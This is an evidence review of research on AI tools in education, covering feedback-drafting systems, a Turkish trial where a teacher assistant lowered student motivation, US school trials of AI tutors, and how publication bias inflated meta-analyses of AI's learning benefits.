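Most teachers don't have time to write as many comments on students' work as they would like. Two trials added to the review in November tested comments drafted by AI, which a teaching assistant could use, edit or ignore. Both trials took place in American universities.

*AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions* (Lu, Ju and colleagues, 2026) tested a system called FeedbackWriter in an introductory economics course at the University of Michigan with 354 students and 11 teaching assistants. For each item in the marking scheme, FeedbackWriter highlights the relevant sentences in the essay, assesses whether the student has satisfied the item, and drafts either praise or a question that points to what is missing. A student who had discussed only how a tax affects consumers might get the question "Who is bearing the burden of the tax?" The box for the final comment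 starts empty so that teaching assistants can't approve the AI's comments by doing nothing.

The assistants were randomly assigned to get AI suggestions on either the first essay or the second. With the suggestions, they gave nearly twice as much feedback without taking longer. Their students' revised essays were about 0.50 SD better, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. But those students did no better on a quiz about the same economics material, taken the day after the revised essay was due.

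Essay marks probably rose more than quiz scores because the AI comments followed the marking scheme item by item, so a student who acted on them would add exactly what the markers were looking for. Assistants also marked the revised essays with the same version of the software they had used on the drafts, so the AI could have influenced the marks too. The quiz was optional and had about 300 takers per essay, so a modest gain in learning could have gone undetected. But the result resembles those of trials in which students used AI themselves and often produced better work without learning more, even though no student used the AI in this one.

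FeedbackWriter also needed a lot of preparation. The researchers worked with the instructors over two semesters, partly to rewrite marking schemes that worked for assistants but not for the model. For example, "Perform a thorough welfare analysis" became an instruction to explain why deadweight loss (the value a policy destroys) exists and to mention that it is large. This preparation can be worthwhile for a university course that sets hundreds of students the same two essays every term, but it probably isn't for a high school teacher who sets a new essay for 25 pupils.

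In *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026), Mahinpei and colleagues tested a simpler system in a machine learning course with 11 teaching assistants and 88 students. After a teaching assistant marked an answer, the model drafted a short comment based on the problem, the instructor's solution, the marking scheme and the student's answer. The drafts made students about 11 percentage points more likely to get a comment. They also made comments longer, but students found them about as useful as comments written without AI. Teaching assistants spent about as long per character as before, so the longer comments probably took them more time in total.

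Neither trial had a group that got the AI's comments unedited, so we don't know how much the assistants' checking contributed. Results from student-facing tools suggest that human checking may sometimes add little. In Brazil, human graders added nothing to the effect of automated feedback on exam scores. Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave 197 American college students either multimedia feedback from GPT-5 or comments that an educator had written in advance, and the two groups learned equally well. However, the software in these studies seldom had to understand a long argument. An assistant who catches one badly wrong comment may also be worth having even if average results don't change.

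### A teaching assistant that lowered motivation

The most worrying result comes from *Generative AI Can Harm Teaching*, a draft by Sungu, Lira and Duckworth released in June 2026. It is the only one of the 12 papers that tested a general AI assistant for teachers and measured how their students did. The trial ran in a Turkish chain of private schools in spring 2025, with 193 teachers and 2,816 students in grades 5 to 12.

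The assistant ran on GPT-4o and could draw on national curriculum materials. It had ready-made options for tasks such as planning, homework, exams and feedback. According to *The Classroom AI Reality Check*, the researchers randomly assigned 85 subject departments in 14 schools, because teachers in a department share materials. Some departments carried on as usual, some got the assistant and an hour of training, and others got the same plus emails encouraging them to use the assistant.

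Students whose teachers had the assistant found their courses less enjoyable, less interesting and less important. Their intrinsic motivation was 0.11 SD lower, which would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 46th. The drop was larger where teachers had used AI heavily before the trial. Average exam scores didn't change.

Among students of lower-performing teachers, exam scores fell by 0.129 SD and confidence by 0.183 SD, according to Kirschner, in *Efficient ≠ Good*. An outside body set the exams, so easier or harder marking by the teachers can't explain the fall. But two features of the data make it harder to interpret:

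- The researchers classed a teacher as lower-performing if the teacher's students had scored worse than others in the same department before the trial. Some of those teachers may simply have had weaker classes. The assistant's materials could then have suited weaker *students* badly, whatever the teacher's skill.
- Many students scored near the top of the exam, which leaves little room to detect a gain or even a modest loss among the strongest. The contrast between the two groups of teachers could be partly a product of the exam.

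The motivation result also has a weakness, because the researchers didn't measure motivation before the trial. With only 85 departments, the groups could have differed in motivation from the start.

#### Students were not told

The trial in Turkey didn't test whether knowing that their teachers used AI can affect students' motivation. The claim that it can appears in the social media preview of Meltzer's article on the November update, under the title "AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don't let the kids know." Walker and colleagues state that nobody told the students in the trial about the AI use. Some may have guessed, but the trial didn't compare students who knew with students who didn't.

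Keeping quiet about AI may not protect students' motivation. Motivation fell among the Turkish teachers' students even though no one had announced the assistant to them. Only one paper in the update, by Morris and Maes, tested the effect of a label. They told some adults that their coding feedback came from a human and others that it came from AI, when all of it came from AI. People engaged somewhat more with the "human" feedback, but the difference wasn't statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of comparisons they had made.

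#### What the teachers did with it

About two-thirds of teachers' conversations with the assistant produced materials such as lecture notes, homework and exams. Only 16% were about instructional support, such as correcting a misconception or adapting work for different students. Half of all conversations had no more than two prompts. Sungu and colleagues take this to mean that teachers mostly accepted what they got, but teachers may have revised the material afterwards in a word processor, where the researchers couldn't see it.

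Sungu offers two explanations in FutureEd's *When Teachers Rely on AI, Student Engagement Drops, Study Finds*. Teachers who use AI-written material may lose their personal voice and become duller, and weaker teachers may use the material unedited while stronger ones treat it as a first draft. Kirschner argues that teachers come to understand the content and anticipate students' mistakes by preparing the lesson themselves. If he is right, even a perfect lesson plan could lead to worse teaching when someone else has written it. That would reconcile the Turkish result with the English one, since experts who rate a plan can't see how well the teacher understands it.

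All of this is guesswork, because the researchers did not observe lessons or analyse the materials. Teachers in the comparison group could also use any other AI they liked, so the trial compared one assistant with whatever teachers would otherwise have done. Sungu thinks this may have hidden some of the harm from AI. It could equally mean that the harm came from something specific to this assistant, such as material that followed the official curriculum too closely.

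### Why the two trials seem to disagree

Tutor CoPilot seemed to help weaker educators most, while the Turkish assistant seemed to hurt weaker educators' students. Much of the contrast Walker and colleagues draw between these results comes from differences in what was measured.

| | Tutor CoPilot | Turkish assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Main use | One reply in a live chat | Materials for lessons, homework and exams |
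| Students' attitudes | No significant change in their survey answers | Motivation down 0.11 SD |
| Exams at the end of the study | No effect found | No average effect |
| Students of weaker educators | 9 points more likely to pass a quiz straight after the session | Exam scores down 0.129 SD |

Neither trial found that AI raised average exam scores. The trials' results conflict only in the last row, which compares a quiz taken minutes after a session with an exam taken after weeks of teaching. An AI tool could plausibly improve quiz scores without improving exam scores.

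If the conflict is real, it has several possible explanations. Lecture notes take more time and subject knowledge to check than a two-line reply, and weaker teachers may lack that knowledge. Tutor CoPilot also drew on experienced educators' reasoning about mistakes and offered a choice of strategies, while the Turkish assistant followed teachers' requests. Finally, FEV's tutors had often been sending scripted replies, so the tool may have replaced poor responses, while the Turkish teachers may have replaced decent materials of their own.

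Nobody has tested these explanations. The trials differed in country, subject, type of educator and much else, so comparing them can't show which difference mattered. A better experiment would give all teachers the same assistant and randomly require some to revise its output before using it. If scores fell only among the students of weaker teachers who didn't have to revise, that would support Sungu's explanation that weaker teachers use AI as a crutch.

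In *Complementing Teachers*, Barrera-Osorio and Muñoz-Morales (2026) randomly assigned low-income public secondary schools in Bogotá, Colombia, to get an AI lesson-planning platform for their maths teachers. The platform is meant to help teachers adapt lessons to the different levels within a class, a use that was rare in Turkey. Unlike the English trial, this one measures whether students learn more.

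## What studies in US schools show

The March review found no US studies of student-facing tools in K-12 schools. Three of the 14 papers on student-facing tools were from the United States, but all three studied people at universities. Two of the trials of educator-facing tools, one of Tutor CoPilot and one of smart glasses worn by teachers, measured what American pupils learned. Pupils in the smart-glasses trial also used tutoring software, but so did the comparison group, so the trial couldn't show whether the software helped.

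The March review excluded tutoring software that predates large language models, although some of it came out of AI research. Cognitive Tutor, an algebra program developed at Carnegie Mellon University, estimates which skills a student has mastered and picks problems to match. Researchers tested it and ASSISTments, the platform for setting and marking assignments, in large randomized trials. High schools using Cognitive Tutor saw no gain in the first year of its main trial and a gain of about 0.2 SD in the second. Seventh-graders in Maine who did their maths homework on ASSISTments gained 0.18 SD. *One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) puts the usual gain from maths practice software at 0.05 to 0.20 SD. A school considering an AI tutor could often buy the older software instead, so that range is a better benchmark for AI tutors than zero.

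Even for newer tools, the March review's count of "none" meant only that the team had found no studies. The review covered papers up to October 2025, and one of the five US K-12 studies in the November update, a report on a product called Coursemojo, has a cover date of July 2025. If that report was already public, the count should have been one, though the team may have gone by the date of a later version. Other studies were unfinished at the time. The largest randomized trial of the five began 12 days after the Hub announced the March review.

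### One maths lesson with an AI tutor

That trial, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues' *Making AI Tutoring Productive* (2026), took place in 20 schools in Hamilton County, Tennessee, the district that includes Chattanooga. In late March 2026, 6,997 students in grades 6 to 8 spent one maths lesson on NUMI, a practice platform the team had built for the experiment. About a week later, they took a short test in class.

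Everyone got the same videos, practice problems and immediate marking. The software then made two separate random choices for each student:

- **Whether the student had an AI tutor.** Students without it saw a worked solution after a wrong answer. Students with it got a step-by-step walkthrough, and could ask for help getting started or type questions. The tutor avoided giving direct answers.
- **Whether the student had to follow a mastery rule.** Under the rule, students had to get three problems in a row right before moving on. The others could move on much sooner.

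Researchers call this a crossed design because it produces all four combinations. It let the team test the idea that students have little reason to use a tutor if they can skip a problem they got wrong, and more reason if they must solve the next one alone. A third random assignment determined which of two topics each student practised. The test covered both topics, so the one a student hadn't practised served as a baseline.

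The tutor slowed students down. Under the mastery rule, students with the tutor completed about 6.9 problems in the first exercise, compared with about 9.8 for students without it, and took slightly more time. But after a wrong answer, students with the tutor were 8.5 percentage points more likely to get the next attempt right, although they took almost three minutes longer to return to a correct answer.

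Very little of this lasted until the test. The table gives the share of correct answers on the two questions about the topic students had practised.

| | No AI tutor | AI tutor |
|---|---|---|
| Free to move on | 39.0% | 37.0% |
| Three in a row required | 37.0% | 39.2% |

Students with both the tutor and the rule did no better than students with neither. The lesson itself had a small effect, since students with neither got 33.6% right on the topic they hadn't practised.

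The encouraging result comes from one test question, which matched the first exercise. Under the mastery rule, 40.2% of students with the tutor got it right, compared with 37.0% of those without. Walker and colleagues call this gain significant, but in the August version of the paper it falls just short of the usual standard (p = 0.065). Oreopoulos and colleagues call it suggestive and note that it is nearly as large as the benefit of practising at all. The gain is also one result among several, and the comparison group under the mastery rule happened to score a little lower than students who were free to move on.

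The mastery rule on its own nearly doubled the share of students who got three problems in a row right in the first exercise, from 30% to 58%, but had no detectable effect a week later. Progress shown on a software dashboard may therefore not reflect lasting learning. Some students may have reached three in a row by guessing or by seeing the same kind of problem many times.

The null result deserves some weight because the software assigned individual students rather than whole schools, so the trial could reliably detect an overall difference of about 0.07 SD. The comparison was also demanding, since students without the tutor had good practice software with worked solutions. But one lesson is very little exposure, and four questions make a crude test. The website also ran slowly early in the week, which probably hurt the AI group more because the tutor needed more back-and-forth. The trial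 is good evidence that adding an AI tutor to one lesson changes little, but only weak evidence about the effect of using one for a year.

### An English programme in Tennessee and Texas

Two of the five studies tested Coursemojo, the only product in the five that schools can buy. Sixth-graders read a text from their normal English curriculum while an AI assistant asks what the text is about, guides them through a closer reading and comments on their writing. Teachers can see what students have misunderstood.

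*Coursemojo Efficacy Study* (Schechter, Gulemetova and colleagues, 2025) followed schools in one Tennessee district for the 2024–25 school year. A second study with the same title, by Schechter and colleagues, covered a Texas district in the same year. Neither study assigned schools at random.

| | Tennessee | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Schools with Coursemojo | 6 | 2 |
| Comparison schools | 6 | 11 |
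| Students | 2,203 | 3,327 |
| Gain on the state English test | about 8 points | 10.5 points |
| The same gain in SD | 0.12 | 0.07 |

The Texas gain is larger in points but smaller in SD because the two states score their tests on different scales. An effect of 0.12 SD would move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. The studies' strengths are that they lasted a whole school year in ordinary classrooms and that their main outcome was a test neither the company nor the researchers wrote.

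The main weakness is the small number of schools. A new principal or a stronger English department could easily produce a difference of this size. If differences between schools still accounted for 2% of the variation in scores after every adjustment, they alone would typically move the result by about 0.11 SD when comparing two schools with 11, and by about 0.08 SD when comparing six with six. The first figure is larger than the whole effect in Texas. The reports give p-values of 0.008 for Texas and below 0.001 for Tennessee, which seem far too low for so few schools.

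The groups in Tennessee also differed from the start. In the Coursemojo schools, 40% of students were economically disadvantaged, compared with 25% in the others, and autumn reading scores were 0.11 SD lower. Schechter and colleagues adjusted for this, as the What Works Clearinghouse requires for a gap of that size. The Coursemojo schools' later advantage is somewhat more impressive because they started behind, but these differences also show that the two sets of schools weren't very alike.

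One of the Texas results looks too large to fit the others. The share of students who passed the state test was 10 points higher with Coursemojo (70% against 60%), but if every student had gained 0.07 SD, the pass rate would have risen by less than three points. So the gain must have been concentrated among students close to the pass mark. Coursemojo may help these students most. The two schools may also have given them extra attention, as schools under pressure from state tests often do.

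The Texas students also took NWEA MAP, a widely used commercial reading test, and Walker and colleagues report no significant difference on it. The Texas brief gives no overall MAP result. It reports a gain of 0.36 SD for special education students, only 69 of whom were in Coursemojo schools, and lists MAP among the tests on which Coursemojo students "consistently outperformed their peers." The *Coursemojo (Mojo)* page on Evidence for ESSA, a website that rates school programmes against the evidence tiers in federal law, gives different figures for Texas, 0.11 SD on the state test and 0.16 SD on MAP. The page's student total implies a larger Texas sample, which may explain the difference. A district that wants to rely on the Texas study could ask for the full report.

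Both reports also compare students who used Coursemojo often with those who used it rarely. In Tennessee, frequent users scored 18 points higher than infrequent ones, and Schechter and colleagues write that frequency of use "directly determined" the results. This comparison can't show that use caused the difference, because students who miss a lot of school use any program less and also score lower.

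It isn't clear who paid for the studies. The Texas brief lists no funder, and Coursemojo publishes both reports on its own website. LXD Research, which carried out the studies, describes itself as independent, but it also awarded the product its "moderate evidence" badge. A company that sells to schools has an interest in such a badge because schools need this kind of evidence to spend some federal money.

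### A neuroscience chapter from Google

Heldreth, Vardoulakis and colleagues (2026) tested Learn Your Way, an experimental Google tool that turns a textbook chapter into a more interactive lesson. A research firm recruited 58 American high school students, who learned about neuroscience with either the tool or an ordinary digital textbook. Those who used the tool scored higher on tests immediately afterwards and three to seven days later, and liked the experience more.

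Learn Your Way adapted the text, added quizzes, gave feedback and prompted students to review what they had missed. Any of these could have raised scores. Self-testing helps students learn even on paper, so a fairer comparison would have given the textbook group quiz questions too. Google's own researchers ran the study, and it was small enough that it could have exaggerated the effect.

The students were in K-12, but the study took place outside their schools. It shows that paid volunteers can learn a chapter well with the tool, but a teacher whose 30 students didn't volunteer may get a different result.

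### Maths practice after ChatGPT

In the fifth study, Rismanchian and colleagues compared maths problems that are easy to paste into a chatbot with problems that are hard to paste. They did not test a school product, but used records of 3.2 million interactions with ALEKS, a maths practice program, from students in grade 5 up to college.

The easy problems consist of text, and the hard ones involve graphs. Anything that affected maths in general after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, such as the aftermath of the pandemic, should have changed results on both kinds about equally.

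Older students sped up on the text problems when unsupervised. Walker and colleagues report that on later supervised questions, which tested retention, the odds of answering a text problem correctly fell by about 25% relative to graph problems.

A 25% fall in the odds of a right answer is smaller than it sounds. The odds are the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one, so a student who gets 80% of problems right has odds of 80 to 20, or 4. Reducing those odds by a quarter gives 3, which means 75% correct. A student who gets 50% right would fall to about 43%. These losses are averages over all students, including those who never used a chatbot, so the students who did probably lost more.

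These students took less time on text problems, whereas weaker readers should take longer. This is evidence against the rival explanation that students' reading got worse after the pandemic, which would hurt them more on text than on graphs.

The study also includes no direct observation of students using AI. Its data combine schoolchildren with college students, so the loss in K-12 alone could be smaller. The method will get harder to repeat because current chatbots can read a photo or screenshot of a graph, which removes the difference between the two kinds of problem. In newer data, the gap could shrink even if students were copying more.

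### Two years of Khanmigo

The most informative American trial came out in August, too late for the November update. It tested Khanmigo, the AI tutor of Khan Academy, a non-profit whose maths exercises many US schools use. Khanmigo asks guiding questions and doesn't give answers. Oreopoulos and Low ran the trial for two school years in 18 middle schools in the same Tennessee district as NUMI.

The students were behind in maths and already had a daily remedial session of 25 to 40 minutes. In each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two of the three grades to spend those sessions on Khan Academy with Khanmigo. The other grades had their usual sessions, which in 14 of the 18 schools included other maths software.

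Students in the chosen grades gained about 0.06 SD more per school year on the NWEA MAP maths test, with a plausible range of about zero to 0.13 SD. The extra gain was 0.02 SD in the first year and 0.08 SD in the second, when students practised more, but the two estimates aren't statistically distinguishable.

In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, prefers a figure of 0.14 SD, the estimated effect for a student who took part for all of the second year. Many students left the remedial sessions once they had caught up, so the researchers scaled up the average effect to get this estimate. The scaling assumes that students gained nothing more from the program after they left. If they kept some benefit, 0.14 is too high. Khan also notes that his organisation had no part in designing or running the trial.

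#### Was it the AI?

The trial can't separate the effect of Khanmigo from that of the exercises, because students got both. Oreopoulos and Low think the exercises produced most of the gain. Students gained about 0.007 SD per hour of practice, which could have come from the exercises alone, since an earlier study of Khan Academy without the AI tutor found an average of 0.005 and about 0.009 in the classrooms that used it best.

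Students made little use of Khanmigo. The researchers could match messages to exercises for 563 students in the study's second year. Of these students, 96% tried Khanmigo at least once, but the typical student messaged it on only a third of practice days, and in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they had made a mistake. Bare answers to Khanmigo's questions made up 39% of messages, clicks on suggested prompts 24%, and replies like "idk" or requests for the answer 13%. Another 9% had nothing to do with maths, including requests for raps and jokes. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

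Oreopoulos told Chalkbeat that the technology was "ready to go" for a keen student who wanted a good tutor. But most of these students were struggling with maths, and they seldom asked for help even when it was one click away. Making the tutor more prominent may not be enough to change that. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically on the exercise page, but students didn't send detectably more messages.

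In the NUMI experiment, the AI tutor offered help after mistakes without waiting to be asked. Students with both the tutor and the mastery rule got an average of 2.3 walkthroughs in one lesson, and 42% typed something substantive about maths. A week later, they still remembered no more than students who had neither, so getting students to use an AI tutor may not be enough to make it work. A year of such lessons might have a different result, and testing that would be more useful than running another trial in which students can ignore the tutor.

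Use was even lower in a study that Stanford researchers released in June. It appears to be the trial of an AI reading tutor that nearly half the students never opened. According to LA School Report, students averaged about two minutes a week in one district and five in another. They were supposed to do two 30-minute sessions.

Even a gain of 0.06 SD is good value at Khanmigo's price, whichever part of the program produced it. The licence costs about $15 per student per year, and the schools already had staff for the sessions. Human tutoring several times a week typically raises scores by 0.2 to 0.4 SD but costs thousands of dollars per student.

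The researchers registered Tennessee's state maths test as a main outcome alongside MAP, but they don't have the scores yet. Khan Academy uses students' MAP results to choose their exercises, so the practice may have suited that test particularly well. A gain on the state test would show that the improvement isn't limited to MAP.

### Accelerate's evaluations

Accelerate, the funder of tutoring research that cited the March counts, commissioned its own studies of AI tools during the 2025–26 school year. The studies were all quasi-experimental and together followed about 21,000 students in 14 states. Their main advantage is that Accelerate promised to publish every result, and the companies and districts agreed to this before they saw any data, which stops companies from dropping unfavourable results. But Accelerate chose products that schools were already using, so the results may be better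 than a typical product would get.

#### LitLab

LitLab listens to young children reading aloud and scores their speed and accuracy, so a teacher doesn't have to sit with each child. Accelerate's *Can an AI Tool That Listens Help Young Children Learn to Read?* (2026) summarises a study in nine Arkansas elementary schools. The researchers matched 208 pupils in kindergarten to grade 2 who used LitLab with 202 similar pupils in other classrooms. After just under 14 weeks, the LitLab pupils scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than the comparison pupils on the state literacy test, enough to move an average child to about the 65th percentile.

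That is by far the largest effect in any of these school studies. There are good reasons to doubt its size, and the researchers wrote that the result "warrants scrutiny before it warrants confidence." Studies of reading technology find an average effect of about 0.16 SD, and LitLab pupils practised for only about half the planned time.

The matching is the study's weakest part, because the only earlier reading score available had two levels, "ready" and "at risk". If that rating splits a bell curve down the middle, the standard deviation among children with the same rating is still about 60% of the whole group's. A LitLab pupil and the matched pupil could therefore have started far apart, and nobody could check whether the groups' starting difference was within the What Works Clearinghouse's limit of 0.25 standard deviations. The 18 LitLab teachers had volunteered and families had opted in,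 so both may have been unusually keen.

The researchers also changed the main outcome from the one they had registered, scores on specific reading skills, to the overall test score so that they could combine the three grades. All nine estimates for the original outcome were in LitLab's favour, but none was significant after the researchers adjusted for the number of statistical tests. LitLab may well help, but a randomized trial would probably find a smaller effect.

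#### Goblins

About 6,000 middle school students in Deer Valley, Arizona, had access to Goblins, a maths tutor that can talk in the voice of a cartoon version of their teacher. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) reports that students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher on a year-end test than similar students who used it less or not at all.

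Barshay says the study can't show that Goblins caused the gain, because regular users may have been more motivated. Accelerate hopes to fund a randomized trial. The more useful finding is that half the students did at least two problems a week, whereas many educational programs get only about 5% of students to use them as recommended. But two problems a week is not much, and only 6% of students used Goblins for half an hour a week.

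Accelerate converted the Goblins result to about three extra months of learning and the LitLab result to two to three months, even though the LitLab effect was more than three times as large in standard deviations. The conversion depends on how much students normally learn in a year, and young children's reading improves much faster than middle schoolers' maths. School leaders who compare products by "months of learning" could easily pick the wrong one.

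### Which grades and subjects have evidence

American schools now have at least some causal evidence in these areas:

| Grades | Subject | Kind of tool | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| K–2 | Reading | Program that listens to children read | One QED |
| Elementary | Reading | AI reading tutor | One trial with very little use |
| 3–6 | Maths | AI advice for human tutors | One RCT |
| 6 | English | Assistant tied to the curriculum | Two QEDs |
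| 6–8 | Maths | AI tutor inside practice software | Two RCTs in one district |
| 5 to college | Maths | Chatbots that students find themselves | One QED |
| High school | Neuroscience | Interactive textbook | One RCT with 58 students |

The best evidence is for middle school maths, where the gains are no larger than those from the older practice software. The Khanmigo and NUMI trials both took place in Hamilton County, and the NUMI lesson fell in the middle of the Khanmigo trial's last term, so some students were probably in both. A district with different students or stronger maths teaching can't assume the same results.

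No comparable studies cover history, foreign languages or ordinary science lessons, and writing was studied only as part of Coursemojo. None of these studies compared American schoolchildren who were given a general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT or Gemini, with classmates who weren't. High schools have the least evidence. Apart from the ALEKS records, it comes from 58 volunteers who each studied one topic.

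## Why dozens of meta-analyses report large benefits

The 52 studies that Walker and colleagues count gave mixed results on learning, but meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies into an average effect, have been much more positive. Barshay reports in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (2026) that all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education found substantial benefits.

Researchers usually report such an average as Hedges' g, the effect in standard deviations, reduced slightly (by about 2% in a study of 40 students) because small samples overstate it. *Effects of GenAI interventions on student academic performance* (Gu and Yan, 2025) found g = 0.683 across 19 studies, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 75th. *Color Me Confounded* (Lawson, Martella and colleagues, 2026) examines two other prominent meta-analyses, one by Deng and colleagues that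 found 0.70 across 62 studies and one by Wang and Fan that found 0.87 across 51.

These numbers are hard to believe, because they imply that a chatbot is about twice as effective as frequent human tutoring, for a tiny fraction of the money. Gu and Yan's detailed results are even odder. Students whose teachers supported their use of AI gained 1.43 SD, enough to lift an average student above 92% of the others, while students without that support gained 0.08 SD. Two of the 19 studies had no comparison group and only tested the same students more than once.

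Some meta-analyses do find small effects. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (Maier, Gunzenhäuser and colleagues, 2026) looked only at programming. Its average effect on learning stayed between 0.06 and 0.21 SD whichever single study was left out. The effect on developers' productivity was larger, at 0.33 SD, which fits the pattern of AI improving people's work while they use it but leaving much smaller gains afterwards.

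### What went into the averages

Patrick O'Neill, who teaches at Ivy Tech, a community college in Bloomington, Indiana, audited 14 of the 39 meta-analyses for his 2026 preprint, *Presumed Effective*, and found serious problems in every one. Barshay reports that O'Neill described crude errors, including impossible statistics and references to papers that don't exist, and that some of the underlying studies cited work on generative AI from before the technology was public. O'Neill thinks a reader could have caught some of the errors from the abstracts alone.

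The comparisons in the studies matter more than the typing errors. In one study, nursing students who spent three hours a week studying with an instructor who used AI did better than students who had no study sessions at all. That difference could come entirely from the three extra hours of teaching a week. The outcome in another study was anxiety, which was lower among students who had chatted with a bot. Averaging the results of studies like these doesn't fix their problems, and it makes those problems harder to see.

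Beth Tipton, an expert on meta-analysis at Northwestern University, objects to asking whether AI in education works. She compares it to asking whether maths education works, when the answer depends on how it is taught. O'Neill makes the same complaint. In *The Problem With Evidence Production on AI in Education*, Williamson quotes O'Neill's conclusion that none of the 14 meta-analyses "had a coherent construct", meaning that none had defined one thing whose effect it was averaging.

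The 14 papers together have more than 3,000 citations and gain about 200 a month. Justin Reich of MIT, who hosted a webinar on the audit, says that all 39 meta-analyses are flawed. His claim is an inference for the 25 that O'Neill didn't audit, though other researchers have reached a similar diagnosis in a different way.

Lawson and colleagues re-examined the individual experiments behind the Deng and the Wang and Fan averages. They checked whether the ChatGPT group and the control group in each experiment had the same teaching methods, study time, and amount of practice with the kind of test used. Often the groups differed in something besides ChatGPT, or the paper didn't give enough information to tell. This was also true when the ChatGPT group learned more, which was the most common result. Weidlich and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT in Education*, checked a subset of Deng's studies against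 three basic requirements: a precise description of what the ChatGPT group did, the same for the control group, and a valid measure of learning. Only a small minority met all three. Deng and colleagues had acknowledged weak baseline controls and simplistic outcome measures in their own paper.

In 1983 the psychologist Richard Clark argued that media don't affect learning and that the gains credited to them come from the teaching methods used with them. Robert Kozma replied in 1991 that a medium can make some methods possible. On either view, a fair test of a medium has to hold the teaching method constant, and researchers seldom do this. An earlier review of virtual reality in science and maths teaching, also led by Lawson, found that only 26% of comparisons adequately controlled both method and content.

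SCALE's stricter selection reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. The Sierra Leone trial, which SCALE accepted, introduced Gemini alongside other changes to the lessons. Readers can look up the details of that trial and discount its result accordingly, which they can't do with an average of 62 studies.

The choice of outcome can even change whether a result is positive or negative. In the Turkish maths trial, the plain chatbot raised practice scores but lowered exam scores. A meta-analysis of "performance" could use the practice scores, while a meta-analysis of learning should use the exam scores. Lawson and colleagues liken a test taken with ChatGPT to an open-book exam, where higher scores are predictable.

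### The paper that a Nature-branded journal retracted

Wang and Fan's meta-analysis was probably the most influential of the 39. The two researchers, from Hangzhou Normal University in China, published it in May 2025 in *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*. The Center for Digital Education first reported that it appeared in *Nature*, a different journal from the same publisher, Springer Nature, and later corrected the error. Wang and Fan recommended "broad use of ChatGPT at various grade levels". Other researchers cited the paper more than 500 times, and companies selling AI to schools shared it widely.

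Magnus Ingebrigtsen and Marko Lukic, of the Arctic University of Norway, went through the paper the following month. In *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025) About ChatGPT*, they reported numerous errors in the data that Wang and Fan had taken from other studies, as well as inconsistent reporting. Two weeks of correspondence with Wang and Fan had not resolved these problems, so Ingebrigtsen and Lukic asked the journal to consider a retraction.

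Their most striking objection concerns the paper's forest plot, a chart that lists each study's effect with the average at the bottom. According to Plagiarism Today's *Study Claiming AI Helps Students Learn Retracted* (2026), Ingebrigtsen and Lukic calculated that the plot implied an average of about 0.5, not the 0.867 given in the text. They also criticised how Wang and Fan had weighted the studies, which can change an average substantially. If a study of 40 students finds a gain of 1.0 SD and a study of 400 finds 0.1, the plain average is 0.55, but an average that counts every student equally is 0.18.

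The journal retracted the paper on 22 April 2026, citing "discrepancies in the meta-analysis" that undermined the editor's confidence in the analysis and its conclusions. Springer Nature said Wang and Fan never responded to attempts to contact them, according to Plagiarism Today.

The retraction settles less than the headlines suggested, because even 0.5 SD would be a very large benefit and the other 38 meta-analyses remain in the literature. Missing studies affect far more of those meta-analyses than arithmetic errors do.

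### How missing studies inflate an average

Publication bias occurs when positive results are published more often than null or negative ones. O'Neill found that two-thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. Such calls give researchers a good reason not to submit disappointing results, though researchers could still submit them, and the calls don't prove that journals rejected any.

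Selective publication can greatly exaggerate a tool's benefit. Suppose an AI tool really raises scores by 0.1 SD. Many teams test it, each with 40 students split evenly between two groups, and journals publish only the significant positive results.

1. In a study this small, chance alone typically moves the result by √(4/40), or about 0.32 SD.
2. To be significant, a result has to be at least 1.96 times as large as that, which is 0.62 SD. Every published study therefore reports at least six times the true effect.
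3. A result of 0.62 lies 1.64 standard errors above the true effect of 0.1. On a bell curve, about 5% of results fall that far out, so journals publish one study in 20.
4. The average of that top 5% lies about 2.06 standard errors above the true effect: 0.1 + 2.06 × 0.32 ≈ 0.75 SD.

A meta-analyst who collects every published study and makes no mistakes will report a benefit of 0.75 SD, between the averages reported by Deng and by Wang and Fan. The table shows the results of the same calculation for other true effects and for larger studies.

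| True effect | Published average, 40 students per study | Published average, 400 students per study |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| 0.1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.33 |

With 40 students per study, the average published effect is about the same whether the tool has no effect or helps a good deal, because the average mostly reflects the size of the studies. Adding more selected results makes that average look more precise without correcting it.

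The example is extreme. If journals also published one in ten of the other results, the average would fall to about 0.30 SD, still three times the true effect. And if only one study in 20 were published, the 51 studies behind Wang and Fan's average would imply about 1,000 experiments, which is implausible for a technology that was two years old. Unpublished studies probably explain only part of the inflation. Researchers who measure several outcomes and report only the best one would also inflate the average, even if every study were published, and unfair comparisons like the one with the nursing students would inflate it further.

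### What remains after correction

Statisticians can use the patterns that selection leaves in published results to estimate what the average effect would have been without it. When journals select for significance, small studies report larger effects than big ones, as the table shows. Researchers can plot each study's effect against its standard error, fit a line, and read off the effect at a standard error of zero, which represents an infinitely large study. Selection also leaves a shortage of results just short of significance. A "selection model" estimates how much less likely such results were to be published and gives more weight to those that were.

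Since nobody knows which model is right, František Bartoš and other statisticians developed a method called robust Bayesian meta-analysis (RoBMA). It fits many models, including some with no bias and some with no effect, and averages their estimates, weighting each by how well its model predicted the data. *Z-Curve Plot* (2025) shows that the same kind of model can also estimate how many studies are missing.

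In *Effect of Artificial Intelligence on Learning* (2026), Bartoš and colleagues pooled 1,840 effects from the studies behind 67 meta-analyses. They found strong evidence of severe publication bias. After adjusting for it, they estimated an average effect of 0.196 SD, about a third of the unadjusted figure, with a plausible range from zero to 0.32.

So most of the conflict with SCALE disappears. An average of about 0.2 SD is close to what the better trials of individual tools found, and close to the top of the usual range for older maths practice software. A gain that size would still be worthwhile if a school could count on it.

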